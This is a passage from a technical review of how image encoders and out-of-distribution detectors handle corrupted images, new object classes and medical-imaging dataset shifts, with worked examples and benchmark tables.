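That transformer learned from labelled ImageNet pictures. For foundation models, *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of encoder, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it tested detection on pictures of plants and animals, scenes and textures. Most encoders did best at or near the final layer, with occasional exceptions, such as DINOv2 giving fewer false alarms at layer 3.

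However, Meza De la Jara and colleagues scored every layer by passing its activations through the final layer's head or projection. That head or projection was never trained on early layers' activations, so those layers may score poorly partly because it fails to extract useful information from them. The results support the idea that late layers are useful for spotting new classes in foundation models. The study didn't include corrupted images, so it doesn't show where fog or blur has the most effect.

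### CLIP embeddings crowd together

Liu and colleagues' DivergenceRadius measures only how far a corruption moves each picture's embedding. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how far apart CLIP's embeddings of different pictures are, using two variances. If $\bar z_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$, $\bar z$ is the average over all images and there are $C$ classes, the variance between classes is

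$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert \bar z_c - \bar z \rVert^2 .$$

The variance within classes is the average squared distance of an image's embedding from its own class average, with each class counting equally.

Bao and colleagues calculated both variances for clean images and for 15 corruptions at five severities each, 76 conditions in all. Both variances fell as severity increased, for every corruption. Foggy cars became more like each other, but also more like foggy trucks. The table shows how strongly each variance correlated with zero-shot accuracy across the conditions.

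| Encoder and test set | Within classes | Between classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

It makes sense that the variance between classes has the strongest correlation, since it measures how far apart the classes are. But severity affects both accuracy and variance, so a high correlation doesn't show that classes crowding together causes the errors. In a zero-shot classifier, shrinking every similarity by the same factor brings the class probabilities closer together but doesn't change the predicted class. To change the prediction, a corruption must also pull embeddings towards the wrong class's sentence or add noise that differs from image to image.

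To explain the crowding, Bao and colleagues use a simplified model with two classes. The encoder's output has a class signal of squared length $m$ and other features of the picture, such as the background, of squared length $a$. A corruption of severity $s$ adds a systematic part, the same for all images, of squared length $s^2 d$, and random noise of squared length $s^2 n$. CLIP then rescales the whole embedding to length one, which gives

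$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{m}{m + a + s^2(d + n)}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{a + s^2 n}{m + a + s^2(d + n)}.$$

With invented values of $m = 4$, $a = 6$, $d = 8$ and $n = 2$, the variances are as follows.

| Severity $s$ | Between classes | Within classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 1 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 4/50 = 0.08 | 14/50 = 0.28 |

The class signal is as strong at severity 2 as at severity 0, but it makes up a smaller share of the embedding, because the embedding's length is fixed and the fog takes up much of the rest. In this model, the variance between classes always falls with severity, but the variance within classes falls only if the systematic part is large enough compared with the noise ($d \geq nm/a$). Since both variances fell in practice, Bao and colleagues conclude that corruptions often add a large systematic part to the embedding.

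This is a plausible account of fog, but the model assumes that corruption never damages the class signal. The signal has its own coordinates, separate from those of the fog and noise, so a new linear probe could always recover the classes. Heavy blur might instead erase the signal before it reaches the embedding, which would also bring the classes closer together. The shrinking variances alone can't show whether the signal is intact or erased.

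### Is the class information lost or only displaced?

Training a new probe on corrupted embeddings, while leaving the encoder unchanged, helps show whether a corruption destroys information or only displaces it. In the two-number example, a probe trained on foggy pictures would put its boundary at $z_1 - z_2 = -3$, halfway between the typical car at −1 and the typical truck at −5. It would separate cars from trucks as well as the old probe did in clear weather, so the fog only displaced the information.

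A new linear probe can also fail for several reasons. Suppose a blur moves the features of cars to (0, 0) and (2, 2), and those of trucks to (0, 2) and (2, 0). No straight line separates the two classes, but a two-layer head could. If the blur instead moves all cars and trucks to (1, 1), no head can tell them apart. This happens either because the pixels no longer show the difference or because the encoder has discarded it.

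| Where the class information is | Can a new linear probe recover it? | Can a more flexible head? | Can a retrained encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced in the embedding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tangled in the embedding | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the image, but not in the embedding | No | No | Yes |
| No longer in the image | No | No | No |

"Yes" here means that recovery is possible with enough training data. Real corruptions will usually produce a mixture of these cases, so it is more useful to calculate the share of the loss that the new probe recovers:

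$$R = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{old}}}.$$

$A_{\text{clean}}$ is the old probe's accuracy on clean images, $A_{\text{old}}$ is its accuracy on corrupted ones, and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the new probe's accuracy on the same corrupted images. If these are 85%, 60% and 78%, the new probe recovers 18 of the 25 lost points, so $R$ is 72%. The other seven points reflect information that was lost in the image or the encoder, or that a linear probe can't extract. The two probes should have the same number of training images, because otherwise a shortage of examples could be mistaken for lost information.

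In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) come close to this test by training new linear probes at different depths of pretrained vision transformers. This avoids the problem of reading early layers through the final layer's head. They found that deeper layers performed worse mainly when the new data differed from the pretraining data. When the difference was large, probes worked best inside the feedforward network, which processes each patch separately. When it was small, they worked best on the normalised output of the attention module, which mixes information between patches.

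*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports a similar experiment that includes corrupted images, using a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset than the usual ImageNet. Probes on the final layer worked well for flowers and CIFAR-10, but intermediate layers became increasingly useful for images with altered contrast or speckle noise. Both layers process the same image, so if a middle layer gives a better probe than the final one, the later layers have either discarded some class information or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't use.

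After the whole encoder was fine-tuned on each dataset, the final layers again gave the best probes. Fine-tuned accuracy was 97.2% for altered contrast and 89.6% for speckle noise, so most of these pictures still contained enough information to be classified. These figures don't show how much of that information was in the original embeddings, because fine-tuning changed the encoder. Fine-tuned accuracy is also the experiment's rough measure of how far each dataset is from the pretraining data, but it could be lower for speckle noise simply because the noise hides more of the object.

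Corrections made without labels are further evidence that some of the information survives. When Schneider and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50's recorded means and variances with those of the corrupted images, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network scores about 76% on clean images, so the correction recovered nearly a third of the lost accuracy.

Bao and colleagues' method, Mint, adjusts CLIP's text embeddings and its layer normalisation to spread the predicted classes apart. At severity 5, it reached 71.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 47.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 59.0% and 39.6% for standard CLIP. Some of that gain comes from using seven text templates, which raised CLIP's accuracy to 61.4% and 41.6% without any adaptation. The remaining gains of 9.6 and 5.4 points must come from information that was still in the images. They don't show that a probe on the original embeddings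 could have recovered that information, because Mint also changes the encoder. The same uncertainty applies to the large gains that Li and colleagues got from fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions.

Two older papers contain parts of a more direct test. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) trained a linear probe on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise and kept a standard probe for clean pictures. It used the noise probe to calculate the accuracy guaranteed under small changes to the image. Running both probes on the same noisy pictures would give $R$.

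*Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (2021) trained a second encoder to map distorted images to the original encoder's embeddings of their clean versions, then trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. This design can help distinguish the last two rows of the table. If the second encoder succeeds on new images where every head on the original encoder fails, the images still contained the information and the original encoder discarded it.

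An embedding can also keep or lose information about the corruption itself. *Substance or Style* (2023) describes a test for this, in which a probe predicts from the embedding alone whether software has blurred the image. A head needs that information when the risk depends on whether the image is sharp, as in the blurred scanner case.

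## Can a system tell an unknown object from a degraded image?

A classifier with a fixed list of labels gets every image of a new class wrong, however clear the picture is. If a share $s$ of the images shows new classes and the classifier is right on a share $A$ of the others, its overall accuracy is

$$A_{\text{all}} = (1 - s)\,A .$$

A classifier that is right on 86% of images of known classes drops to 77.4% when a tenth of the images belong to new classes, because it mislabels all of those. This is a drop of 8.6 points, while the average perturbation in Liu and colleagues' tests lowered the score of a DINOv2 probe of similar accuracy by 1.9 points. A better encoder can reduce the loss from blur, but even a classifier that made no mistakes on known classes would score only 90% on this mix of images.

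The system can do better only if it detects the new objects and withholds a label. Suppose 1,000 images include 100 of new classes, and the classifier is right on 774 of the other 900. A detector flags 80 of the new images but also 90 of the known ones. If it flags right and wrong answers on known classes equally often, it discards about 77 correct answers. The system now handles 777 images correctly instead of 774, so the false alarms cancel nearly all the benefit. Degraded images of known objects are an obvious source of these false alarms.

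### Turning class scores into a warning

Many detectors reuse the logits, the scores $s_k$ that the head gives to the classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(s_k)$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, as CLIP's zero-shot classifier does with similarities.

The oldest detector in common use takes the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability. The maximum logit is the largest $s_k$. The energy-based score is $\log \sum_k \exp(s_k)$, and papers usually call its negative the energy. A low value of any of these three scores suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The numbers below are invented.

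| Picture | Logits: car, truck, bus, bicycle | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car by day | 10, 6, 5, 5 | 97% | 10 | 10.0 |
| Auto-rickshaw by day | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 97% | 5 | 5.0 |
| Car at night | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 61% | 4 | 4.5 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the daytime car and the auto-rickshaw the same confidence. The other two scores separate them clearly. But all three scores rank the car at night below the auto-rickshaw, so any threshold that flags the auto-rickshaw also flags the car at night.

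The maximum logit and the energy-based score can detect unfamiliar images because these tend to produce shorter embeddings, and so smaller logits. Wang and colleagues observed this on small photographs and on pictures of birds. But degradation could also shorten an embedding, so a short embedding doesn't show whether the object is unknown or the image is degraded.

Other detectors measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images. Mahalanobis detectors use the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the embeddings vary, and nearest-neighbour detectors use the distance to the closest training images. ReAct and ASH instead change the network's activations before calculating a score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, while ASH removes a large share of all activations.

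Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar images score 10, 8 and 5 and two unfamiliar ones score 6 and 4, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the detector tends to score unfamiliar images higher. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common unfamiliar objects are, which makes it convenient for comparisons but a poor guide to how many false alarms a system will raise.

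### Two fields with similar methods

Researchers have studied unknown objects in two largely separate fields. In open-set recognition, a system must classify images from known classes and identify everything else as unknown. Researchers usually test this by holding back some classes from a single dataset, for example by training on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and testing on all ten. Studies of OOD detection more often take the unfamiliar images from another dataset, which may also differ in lighting, resolution or style.

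Wang and colleagues tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found that those that did well on one usually did well on the other. On small images, the best training method was Outlier Exposure, which teaches the network to give every class the same probability for each image in a collection of outliers. Combined with the maximum logit, it reached an average AUROC of 98.6% across six OOD datasets.

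Outlier Exposure did much worse on larger benchmarks. A ResNet-50 with standard training averaged 82.7% across new classes and covariate shifts, while Outlier Exposure averaged 78.9% or 71.5%, depending on where the outliers came from. Wang and colleagues traced the earlier success to outliers that resembled the test images. This suggests that training a detector on a few examples of unknown objects may not help it detect others that look different.

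### What do newer detectors respond to?

If new classes come from another dataset, a detector can score well by detecting the change in style. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from new classes they selected with WordNet and by hand. Its 31,807 images, in 637 classes, come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they differ little in style from ImageNet's images.

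The table gives average AUROCs, in percent, for seven of the nine detectors tested on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O also contains new classes, but its images come from a different source than ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions. In every column, the detector should score known classes higher than new ones, even when the images of known classes are corrupted or drawn. ViM combines the class scores with information from the embedding.

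| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 |

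ASH beats the maximum softmax by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD it loses that advantage, and none of the nine detectors beats the maximum softmax by as much as one point. ASH's advantage on OpenImage-O therefore probably came from differences in the images rather than from the new classes.

The ImageNet-C column gives the most direct evidence on whether a system can tell an unknown object from a degraded image. The best detector correctly ranks a corrupted picture of a known object above a clean picture of an unknown one in 55.5% of pairs, and several detectors do worse than chance. On renditions, all of them do worse than chance.

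Newer detectors might flag corrupted and drawn pictures more readily than ImageNet-OOD's new classes simply because those pictures are further from the training images. To test this, Yang and colleagues sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance from the closest ImageNet picture, which they measured with a network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, the newer detectors still flagged ImageNet-R's renditions more readily than ImageNet-OOD's new classes, and the difference was statistically significant for ViM, energy and ReAct. The result depends on how one network measures distance, but it rules out distance alone as the explanation.

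A change that barely affects the classifier can make some detectors score an image as much less familiar. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, down from almost 100%. Before the zoom, three newer detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct) had scored the picture as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Afterwards, those figures fell to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% respectively, while the classifier's own confidence still placed it above 95.3%. This is only one image, but the result is consistent with the averages in the table.

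Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has not learned from any images, so a detector should have no basis for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROCs did stay around 50%, which is chance level. But the detectors confidently flagged strongly blurred images as unfamiliar and rated strongly noisy ones as more familiar than clean photographs. Some of the response to corruption must therefore come from how pixel statistics affect the network's computation, rather than from anything the network has learned.

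### Do two studies disagree about corruption?

Wang and colleagues seem to report the opposite for corrupted images. They tested how well scores from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet separate clean ImageNet pictures from shifted ones. Their new classes also come from the larger ImageNet collection and are split into easy ones and hard ones, which are more similar to the known classes.

| Shifted images | Maximum softmax, AUROC (%) | Maximum logit, AUROC (%) |
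|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 80.5 | 86.7 |
| New classes, easy | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| New classes, hard | 75.0 | 75.1 |

Wang and colleagues count it as a success when a detector flags a corrupted picture, while Yang and colleagues count it as a success when the detector accepts one. Because of this difference, the finding that the maximum logit detects new classes better than it detects corruption doesn't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues' conclusion.

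In Wang and colleagues' results, renditions are the easiest to flag, followed by new classes and then corrupted photographs. Yang and colleagues' AUROCs for the maximum logit imply the same order. Renditions usually look less familiar than new classes (40.4%), and corrupted photographs look very slightly more familiar (52.3%). ImageNet-C includes many mild corruptions that hardly change a picture, which brings its average closer to that of clean images.

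Both studies also find that moving from the maximum softmax to the maximum logit mostly increases the response to covariate shift. In Wang and colleagues' table, the gain is 3.3 points on corruptions and 6.2 on renditions, but about 0.1 on new classes. The claim that newer detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift is therefore a fair description of what the newer scores add, but it does not mean that these detectors give every blurred picture a higher anomaly score than every new object.

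### What should trigger the alarm?

Whether it is a mistake to flag a foggy car depends on what the alarm is for. The table sets out three goals.

| Picture | Flag new classes | Flag likely errors | Flag anything unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy car, classified as a car | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Foggy car, classified as a truck | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Auto-rickshaw | Flag | Flag | Flag |

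Yang and colleagues distinguish new-class detection from failure detection, and the best detector for one is not the best for the other. New-class detection is useful for collecting examples to train the next version of a classifier, where foggy images of a known class such as cars add little. Someone responsible for a car's safety needs failure detection, because they care about errors whatever the cause.

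Maximum softmax beat all eight newer methods at failure detection in every test. On a mixture of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-OOD, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 80.8%, compared with 76.9% for the maximum logit and 60.2% for ReAct. On clean ImageNet with ImageNet-OOD, it beat the maximum logit by 2.8 points at failure detection, although the maximum logit was 0.7 points better at detecting new classes.

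New-class images count as errors under both goals, and Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked them almost identically. The reversal arose because the maximum logit gained its 0.7 points by giving higher scores to ImageNet pictures that the classifier had got wrong. This counts as an improvement in new-class detection because the pictures show known classes, but in a safety system it means more confidence in wrong answers.

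Wang and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the classifier's answers into account, called outlier-aware accuracy. At a given threshold, it is

$$OAA = \frac{N_{\text{accepted, right}} + N_{\text{flagged, shifted, wrong}}}{N} .$$

The numerator counts the accepted images that the classifier labels correctly, plus the flagged images from the shifted data that it would have misclassified. Suppose the test has 50 clean and 50 blurred photographs, of which the classifier gets 40 and 30 right. If the system accepts everything, the measure is 0.70. If it flags 15 blurred photographs, ten of them misclassified, the numerator includes 65 correct labels and ten flags, and the measure is 0.75. If it flags everything, only the 20 misclassified blurred photographs count, and the measure falls to 0.20.

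The measure doesn't reward flagging a blurred photograph that the classifier recognises, which seems right for most uses. However, Wang and colleagues compare detectors by its mean over all thresholds, which differs little between them. With standard training, four of the five scores they tested fall between 0.655 and 0.661, with maximum softmax the highest. The fifth, energy combined with ReAct, gets 0.641. One reason for the small differences is that the mean includes useless thresholds at the two extremes, where the system accepts or flags everything. All the scores share a classifier, so they give identical results there. An engineer would learn more from the best value and the threshold that produces it.

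### Accepting the foggy car

Full-spectrum detection adds corrupted and otherwise altered pictures of known classes to a test of new-class detection. The detector must accept these pictures while still flagging new classes. If all the pictures of known classes were clean, the test couldn't reveal false alarms caused by fog. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) built such a benchmark from ImageNet, with 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNetV2.

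Zhang and colleagues say the benchmark is a significant challenge for all current approaches. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit has an AUROC of 80.5% when the pictures of known classes are clean and 52.3% when they are corrupted. If half the known pictures were clean and half corrupted, the AUROC would be the average of the two, about 66%.

Results from Zhang and colleagues' standard benchmark, which excludes the altered pictures, also support Yang and colleagues' suspicion about where progress has come from. On a ResNet-50, replacing the maximum softmax with ASH raised AUROC from 85.2% to 95.7% on the "far" group of new-class datasets, such as close-up textures, but only from 76.0% to 78.2% on the "near" group. These labels are slightly circular, because for ImageNet Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how hard they were for detectors. The ranking of detectors also changed with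 the known data. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, a nearest-neighbour detector scored 90.6% on the near group and ASH only 75.3%.

In one case, changing the classifier's training helped more than changing the score. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each picture to make it more robust to corruption. It raised ASH's AUROC on the near group from 78.2% to 82.2%. Making a network less sensitive to irrelevant changes may make its scores depend more on the object. But this doesn't always hold, since style augmentation has a similar purpose and made almost no difference.

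Recent detectors haven't solved the full-spectrum problem. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a new way of altering activations and found that it performed about as well as similar methods. A version of the older ASH did best. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) proposes using dual prototypes to detect OOD images under covariate shift while a model is in use.

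### Do foundation models make better detectors?

A foundation model's pretraining data may include objects that its classification head was not trained on, such as auto-rickshaws. The encoder may therefore already represent auto-rickshaws differently from cars, which should make it easier to detect that an image matches none of the known classes.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the unchanged embeddings of six models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder, and found DINOv2 the best at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images by a large margin. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet lowered its performance on three of four OOD datasets. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning trains the encoder to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes but not to preserve differences between anything else.

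*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) tested the idea on street scenes. A foundation model turns the training pictures of the car's vision network into embeddings, and a density model learns where those embeddings are common. The monitor flags any new picture whose embedding falls where they are rare. It doesn't need access to the vision network itself.

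They tried five ways to model the embeddings, from the similarity to the average embedding up to two proper density models. A Gaussian mixture describes the embeddings $z$ as several overlapping clouds,

$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its shape. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation $g$ that turns the embeddings' complicated distribution into one standard bell-shaped cloud. The density at $z$ is the density of the bell at $g(z)$, multiplied by how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z$.

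The training pictures came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken from a car. The pictures with semantic shift showed real hazards on the road or synthetic objects painted into Cityscapes pictures. The table shows the percentage of shifted pictures that the flow-based monitor missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal pictures. Grounding DINO is a foundation model trained to find objects from text descriptions.

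| Shifted pictures | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards | 37 | 59 | 46 | 16 |
| Painted-in objects | 43 | 65 | 69 | 2 |
| Light synthetic fog | 67 | 52 | 83 | 36 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 21 | 9 | 54 | 0 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 47 | 33 | 80 | 5 |
| Synthetic rain | 4 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Real rain | 22 | 58 | 58 | 35 |
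| Real snow | 3 | 34 | 28 | 4 |

Grounding DINO is best or nearly best in every row except real rain, but its success depends on the density model. With the simpler methods, it missed about half of the real hazards. CLIP missed fewer of those hazards with a Gaussian mixture (23%) than with a flow. The 2% for painted-in objects may also be optimistic, because image-generating software can leave traces that a monitor could detect instead of the object.

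DINOv2's robustness makes its poor results on fog and flare less surprising. In Liu and colleagues' tests, fog moved its embeddings less than those of a CLIP encoder with the same architecture. This stability helps a classifier, but it makes fog hard to detect from the embeddings alone. It would be an advantage in full-spectrum detection if DINOv2 were good at detecting new objects. It wasn't on these street scenes, although it was the best detector in the comparison based on ImageNet.

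Keser and colleagues also compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with one trained only on ImageNet. With either density model, CLIP's encoder detected new objects better, while the ImageNet encoder detected fog and rain better. With the Gaussian mixture, the AUROC on the real hazards was 90% for CLIP's encoder and 76% for the ImageNet encoder, but in dense fog it was 85% for CLIP's and 92% for ImageNet's. This matches the expectation that broad pretraining mainly helps with new objects. With Swin-B encoders, though, the foundation model was better at detecting both.

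Three of the four monitors in the table missed essentially none of the street scenes that combined new objects with unfamiliar conditions, such as those in a collection from Indian roads, and DINO missed at most 7%. These images differ from Cityscapes in many ways, and almost any of those differences could have triggered the detection.

The alarms can be useful even when their cause is unknown. Keser and colleagues ran a segmentation network on the Indian scenes. The average overlap between its regions and the true ones was 43.6% on all the pictures and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor scored as most familiar. The monitor therefore identifies harder pictures, but setting aside three-quarters of the data raised the overlap by less than six points. At ten pictures a second, the 95% threshold would also flag a normal picture every two seconds on average.

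The monitor is meant to detect both semantic and covariate shift, and it raises the same alarm for either. A driver or engineer has to look at the image to find out whether there is a mattress on the road or water on the lens.

### Naming the cause

Jaziri and colleagues argue that any detector with a single score will have this problem. They prove that, unless a score uniquely identifies the image, some different distributions of images produce exactly the same distribution of scores. To do this, they take images that share a score and change how often each occurs, which alters the data but not the scores. Some shifts must therefore be indistinguishable, but the proof doesn't show that fog and new objects are among them, so that claim depends on experiments.

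DISC describes each picture with many numbers instead of a single score. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, trained on familiar pictures. DISC adds noise to a new picture at 10 or 20 different strengths and has the model clean up each version. It then compares the versions before and after cleaning, using measures of pixel error, structure, perceived similarity, texture and frequency. New objects and damaged pictures can produce different patterns across these measures, even if a single score would be the same for both.

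Jaziri and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the source of a shifted image. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the five sources were hard photographs of known classes, photographs of new classes, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The classifier was right 62% of the time using DISC, 23% using the energy score alone and 34% using all the ordinary scores together. With any one of four DISC measures tested alone, its accuracy was no higher than about 50%.

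With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DISC's advantage over the combined scores shrank to half a percentage point (71.3% to 70.8%), so several scores that take little compute may be enough in some settings. One way to choose them might be to use Karmacharya and colleagues' finding that corruption often shows up in earlier layers than new classes do.

A classifier can identify an image's source without identifying the kind of shift. Handwritten digits, for example, differ from ImageNet in both their classes and their appearance, so the classifier can recognise them without separating the two. It also needs labelled examples of every source in advance. If it was trained on fog and new animals but not on lens flare, it will assign a picture with lens flare to one of its training sources.

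DISC also detects corruption poorly. Its AUROC for separating ImageNet-C from clean ImageNet was only 55.7%, compared with 65.8% for photographs of new classes and 98.9% for handwritten digits. The ordinary detectors did no better on ImageNet-C, and the maximum logit scored 51.6%, far below the 67.9% that Wang and colleagues reported. Image size may explain part of the gap, because Jaziri and colleagues shrank their ImageNet pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail that distinguishes a sharp photograph from a blurred or noisy one.

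## Which shifts do patients, protocols and scanners produce?

Hospitals usually know things about their images that no detector can recover from the pixels, such as who the patients were, which scanner produced the images and how each diagnosis was made. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses this kind of background information to classify dataset shifts by their causes.

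Their scheme adds the patient's true anatomy, $a$, to the image $x$ and the label $y$. Nobody observes the anatomy directly, and a scan measures it imperfectly. Some of the examples below are theirs and others are invented.

| Shift | What changes | Clinical example | Closest general term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | $P(a)$ | A model built on older patients' brain scans meets younger patients | Covariate shift |
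| Acquisition | $P(x \mid a)$ | Training scans came from a 3-tesla MRI scanner, but the hospital has a 1.5-tesla one | Usually called covariate shift |
| Prevalence | $P(y)$ | A cancer detector moves from a specialist clinic to general screening | Label shift |
| Annotation | $P(y \mid x)$ | Two hospitals grade the same scan by different rules | Concept shift |
| Manifestation | $P(a \mid y)$ | Doctors now find a tumour earlier, when it is smaller | None of the four |

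Population shift is the closest to covariate shift in Shimodaira's sense, so a good predictor stays valid if its training data covered such patients. Acquisition shift fits less well because, as in the earlier example, a scanner that hides calcification changes the chance of cancer given the image. Prevalence, annotation and manifestation shifts are neither covariate nor semantic shifts.

The possible shifts depend partly on where the labels came from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole doesn't change the result of a biopsy, so in that case the disease causes the image, and prevalence and manifestation shift are possible. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change with the image, so population and annotation shift are possible. Acquisition shift can occur in either case. The same photograph of a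 mole could belong to both groups, since a dermatologist may also label it "suspicious" just by looking at it.

When the disease causes the image, the joint distribution has three factors:

$$P(x, a, y) = P(y)\,P(a \mid y)\,P(x \mid a).$$

Prevalence shift changes $P(y)$, manifestation shift changes $P(a \mid y)$ and acquisition shift changes $P(x \mid a)$. Suppose 80% of patients with a disease have a visible lesion on their scans at one hospital, but only 60% at a second. The second hospital's patients may be at an earlier stage, when fewer have lesions, or its scanner may miss a quarter of the lesions. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls both cases conditional shift because both change $P(x \mid y)$, but a better scanner would help only if the scanner is the cause.

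Population and manifestation shift both involve real differences in anatomy. *RadEdit* (2023), which tests biomedical models on artificially edited images, separates them by whether the difference depends on what the model is predicting. For a model that predicts tumours, younger patients are a population shift because their brains differ whether or not they have a tumour, while smaller tumours are a manifestation shift because the disease itself differs.

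None of the five is a semantic shift. A clear example of semantic shift is a disease missing from the label set, as when a classifier whose only labels are "healthy", "pneumonia" and "collapsed lung" receives an X-ray of a patient with tuberculosis. The usual correction for prevalence shift can't be applied here, because it multiplies each training example by $P_{te}(y)/P_{tr}(y)$ and the training set has no tuberculosis examples. This is true even though the change can be described as an extreme prevalence shift, starting from zero.

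Whether a new disease counts as semantic shift depends on how the labels are worded. If a classifier's only labels are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the correct label for a patient who has only tuberculosis is "no pneumonia". By the standard definition there is no semantic shift, and the model can label every patient correctly even if the tuberculosis goes untreated.

### More false alarms from equally clear images

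Prevalence shift can make a model much less useful without changing what any disease looks like. Suppose a detector flags 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients in each setting.

| | Specialist clinic | General screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
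| Correct alarms | 180 | 45 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180/260 = 69% | 45/140 = 32% |

The detector classifies 90% of patients correctly in both the clinic and the screening centre, with the same AUROC and equally clear images. But the share of its alarms that are correct falls from two in three in the clinic to one in three at the screening centre. The embeddings haven't degraded, so a better encoder isn't the obvious answer.

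### Can an encoder tell which hospital made an image?

The most detailed evidence on acquisition shift comes from pathology, the study of diseased tissue. A laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue, usually with a purple and a pink dye, and scans it at high magnification. Software then cuts the very large image into small tiles for the encoder. Laboratories differ in their stains, scanners and image processing, so the same kind of tumour can look more purple at one hospital than at another.

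De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether these differences affect the embeddings. They took 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each of ten pathology foundation models, they trained one linear classifier on the embeddings to predict the cancer type and another to predict the centre. The centre classifiers were 93% to 99% accurate. With Phikon-v2, the most extreme case, accuracy was 99.3% for the centre and 83.0% for the cancer type.

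That comparison puts the encoders at a slight disadvantage, because some tiles may not contain enough of the right tissue to identify the cancer. De Jong and colleagues therefore also examined what caused the errors. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each tile the most common label among the closest training tiles, so the training tiles behind each error can be identified. For breast and colon cancer, they had tiles from all five centres, so if the centre had no effect, about a fifth of the training tiles behind the errors would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such tiles came from the same centre.

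### Two robustness indices with the same name

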